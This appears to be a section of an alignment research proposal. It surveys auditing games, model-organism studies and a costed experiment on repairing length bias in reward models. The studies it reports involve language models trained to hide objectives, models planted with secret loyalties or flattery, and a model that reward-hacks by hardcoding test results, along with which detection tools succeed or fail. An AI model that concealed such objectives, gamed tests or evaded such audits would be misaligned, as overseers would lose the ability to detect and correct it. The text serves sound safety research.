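### Auditing games

The closest precedents are auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a language model and another group tries to discover it. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how, in Anthropic's 2025 game, researchers gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, then trained it to hide them. One of these beliefs was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by doing what it believed they rewarded.

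*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams discovered the objective. The teams' techniques included inspecting the features of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. Anthropic had used this puzzle while developing the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

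Testing on one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in four ways. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

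With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that use the model's internal activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had been trained on written documents to have the behaviour and then given the weaker form of training to conceal it. On models with the stronger concealment training, these tools made the agent slightly worse. Steering the model towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models produced false confessions.

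The agent didn't always find the answer, even with good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, and its sparse features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. For influence functions, a written rule to drop the top 1,000 pairs avoids this problem because anyone can follow it. When the explanation is in words, someone has to work out what to do with it, so the experiment has to specify who does this and what instructions they get.

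In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled more carefully for what an auditor could learn without internal tools. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed attributes. The auditor, again a language model, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. For models that had learned to give no reasons, the auditor predicted correctly 75.0% of the time from the ten decisions alone. The best tool, which uses gradients to trace a decision back to the attributes, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and several other internal tools made almost no difference.

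Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time, so an auditor who knew the rule would have scored between about 95% and 100%. The best tool recovered only 19% to 24% of the possible gain over a baseline of the ten decisions alone. For models that had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking for a reason worked better than any internal tool (81.8% against 79.4%).

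Players succeed in these games by naming or predicting a behaviour, which is the first step from an explanation to a better policy. The games don't test whether the discovery helps anyone repair the model.

### Why success on planted faults may not carry over

Researchers call language models with deliberately planted behaviours "model organisms", and the way they plant a behaviour affects how easily tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to show one of three harmless behaviours, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models with a given behaviour showed it about equally often.

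The tools' success still varied widely. One of them, an activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers. It did so just 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked the behaviour into the ordinary preference data used to train the model, which is probably closest to how natural faults arise. Retraining one family of models with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain these gaps.

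Careless planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had damaged their ability to chat and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original model's. They then planted the same rules again by a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's activations directly into words, tended to improve more on models whose general abilities recovered more. In models with planted biases in medical decisions, less damage went with a more visible race bias but a less visible gender bias. These are correlations, so the damage may not be the cause.

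Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking that a model shows the planted behaviour only when it should, keeps its other abilities, and produces natural text and activations. For the length-biased reward model, the checks would be that the planted bias is about as strong as natural ones and that accuracy on unrelated pairs hasn't fallen. They also average the trained weights with the original ones to reduce damage. In a model with an age bias, keeping 80% of the weight change left the bias about as strong as before, while keeping 60% or less weakened it too much. The same averaging could set the strength of a planted length bias.

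Both studies tested language models with unusual behaviours, so their figures don't apply directly to reward models trained on bad labels. But swapping labels by length creates a similar problem. Every planted error favours the longer answer, whereas a real labeller might choose a long answer because it is more thorough, sounds confident, or contains arithmetic that takes too long to check. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders have shown promise against spurious correlations mainly when the spurious feature is simple, and a bias planted by a one-line rule is very simple.

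A natural bias may not come from the preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) is about biases that a reward model inherits from the language model it is built on. If a preference for longer responses came from that model, dropping pairs would not remove its source, so a method that found every planted error could still fail to repair the natural bias.

Researchers can reduce these risks by planting the same bias in several ways. Besides swapping labels by length, they could simulate a hurried labeller who picks the longer answer only when the two seem equally good, or add new pairs in which a padded wrong answer wins. A method that succeeds with only one of these is probably detecting the planting procedure rather than the bias.

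### What each result would show

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Influence functions beat every other arm, with planted and natural faults and in several reward models | The explanation helps to train better policies when the fault is a length bias. Other faults need their own tests. |
| The reward model improves but the policy does not | The method repairs reward models. Its value for training policies remains unproven. |
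| Best-of-n improves but reinforcement learning does not | The method helps to select answers but has not been shown to help train a policy. |
| The policy improves but the reward model is as sensitive to length as before | The intervention worked, but for a different reason from the one in the explanation. |
| The method beats random removal but not the language-model reader | The method finds bad pairs, but examining the reward model adds nothing to reading the data. |
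| Shuffled scores work as well as real ones | Knowing how much longer the chosen answer is was enough. |
| The method helps with planted faults only | The method can find errors like the planted ones. Developers have no evidence yet that it will help them. |
| The method helps with a natural fault only | The planted fault was a poor imitation, or the result was luck. A second natural fault would help to decide. |
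| The method helps with one reward model only | The result applies to that reward model, and the cause of the difference is unknown. |
| Even the oracle does no better than random removal | The fault was too weak or the test too noisy, so the experiment says nothing about the method. |

The choice of reward models affects how much researchers can learn when a method helps with only one of them. Fein and colleagues tested five, including three that share a training procedure but have different base models. If a method worked on one of those three and failed on the other two, researchers would first investigate the base model. Three unrelated reward models would differ in many more ways, so the cause would be harder to identify.

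### Cost, and a cheaper version

The planted fault has eight arms and the natural one has seven, so ten runs of each arm require 150 reward models and 150 policies. Recomputing the influence and loss rankings for each run requires another 40 reward models. The table uses 7.5 GPU-hours per reward model, as in SAFER's experiments. That is generous for a model of the same size, since SAFER's dataset was almost seven times as large. The 100 GPU-hours per policy is a guess for a small policy and could easily be several times too high or too low.

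| | Number | GPU-hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models for the arms | 150 | 7.5 | 1,125 |
| Reward models for the rankings | 40 | 7.5 | 300 |
| Policies | 150 | 100 | 15,000 |

The total of 16,425 GPU-hours, 91% of which go to the policies, would cost about $33,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. People would need about 33 hours to label the trusted pairs and check the dropped ones, at two minutes per pair, not counting the time to rate the policies' answers.

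To tune their auditor, Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent try 78 versions of it. This took about 25 hours and $600 in fees, and the tuned auditor was one or two points more accurate than the best existing tool. Giving the same budget to influence functions, the loss ranking, the language-model reader and the length count would add $2,400.

The cheaper version starts with best-of-n and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The researchers sample 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions from the starting policy and mark each answer once. Each of the 150 reward models then scores all the answers, and the researchers select its highest-scoring answer to each question. If a reward model can score 50 answers a second, scoring takes about 13 hours in total. Including reward model training, this stage costs roughly $2,900, less than a tenth of the cost of the full experiment.

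Before retraining any reward models, the researchers should check how many questions have at least one correct answer among the 16 sampled. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) points out that a method for choosing from a fixed set of answers can do no better than picking a correct one whenever the set contains one. Suppose that 96% of the questions have a correct answer among the 16, and the biased reward model already picks a correct answer for 94%. Repairing the reward model could then gain at most two percentage points, and the researchers would need harder questions.

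If influence functions beat the language-model reader at this stage, the researchers can then train policies for only the most informative arms: random removal, the reader, influence functions and, for the planted fault, the oracle. This requires 70 policies instead of 150, and the two stages together cost about half as much as the full experiment.

A failure at the first stage is harder to interpret. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that methods that select among a policy's samples depend on how well the policy already covers good answers. Similarly, a repair against padding will look useless if the samples contain almost no padded wrong answers, even though reinforcement learning could have made such answers common.

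The researchers can partly solve this by having a language model write a padded wrong answer to each question and adding it to that question's set of answers. Best-of-n would then test whether the repaired reward model rejects the padded answer. Measuring how often a policy would learn to pad its answers would still require reinforcement learning.
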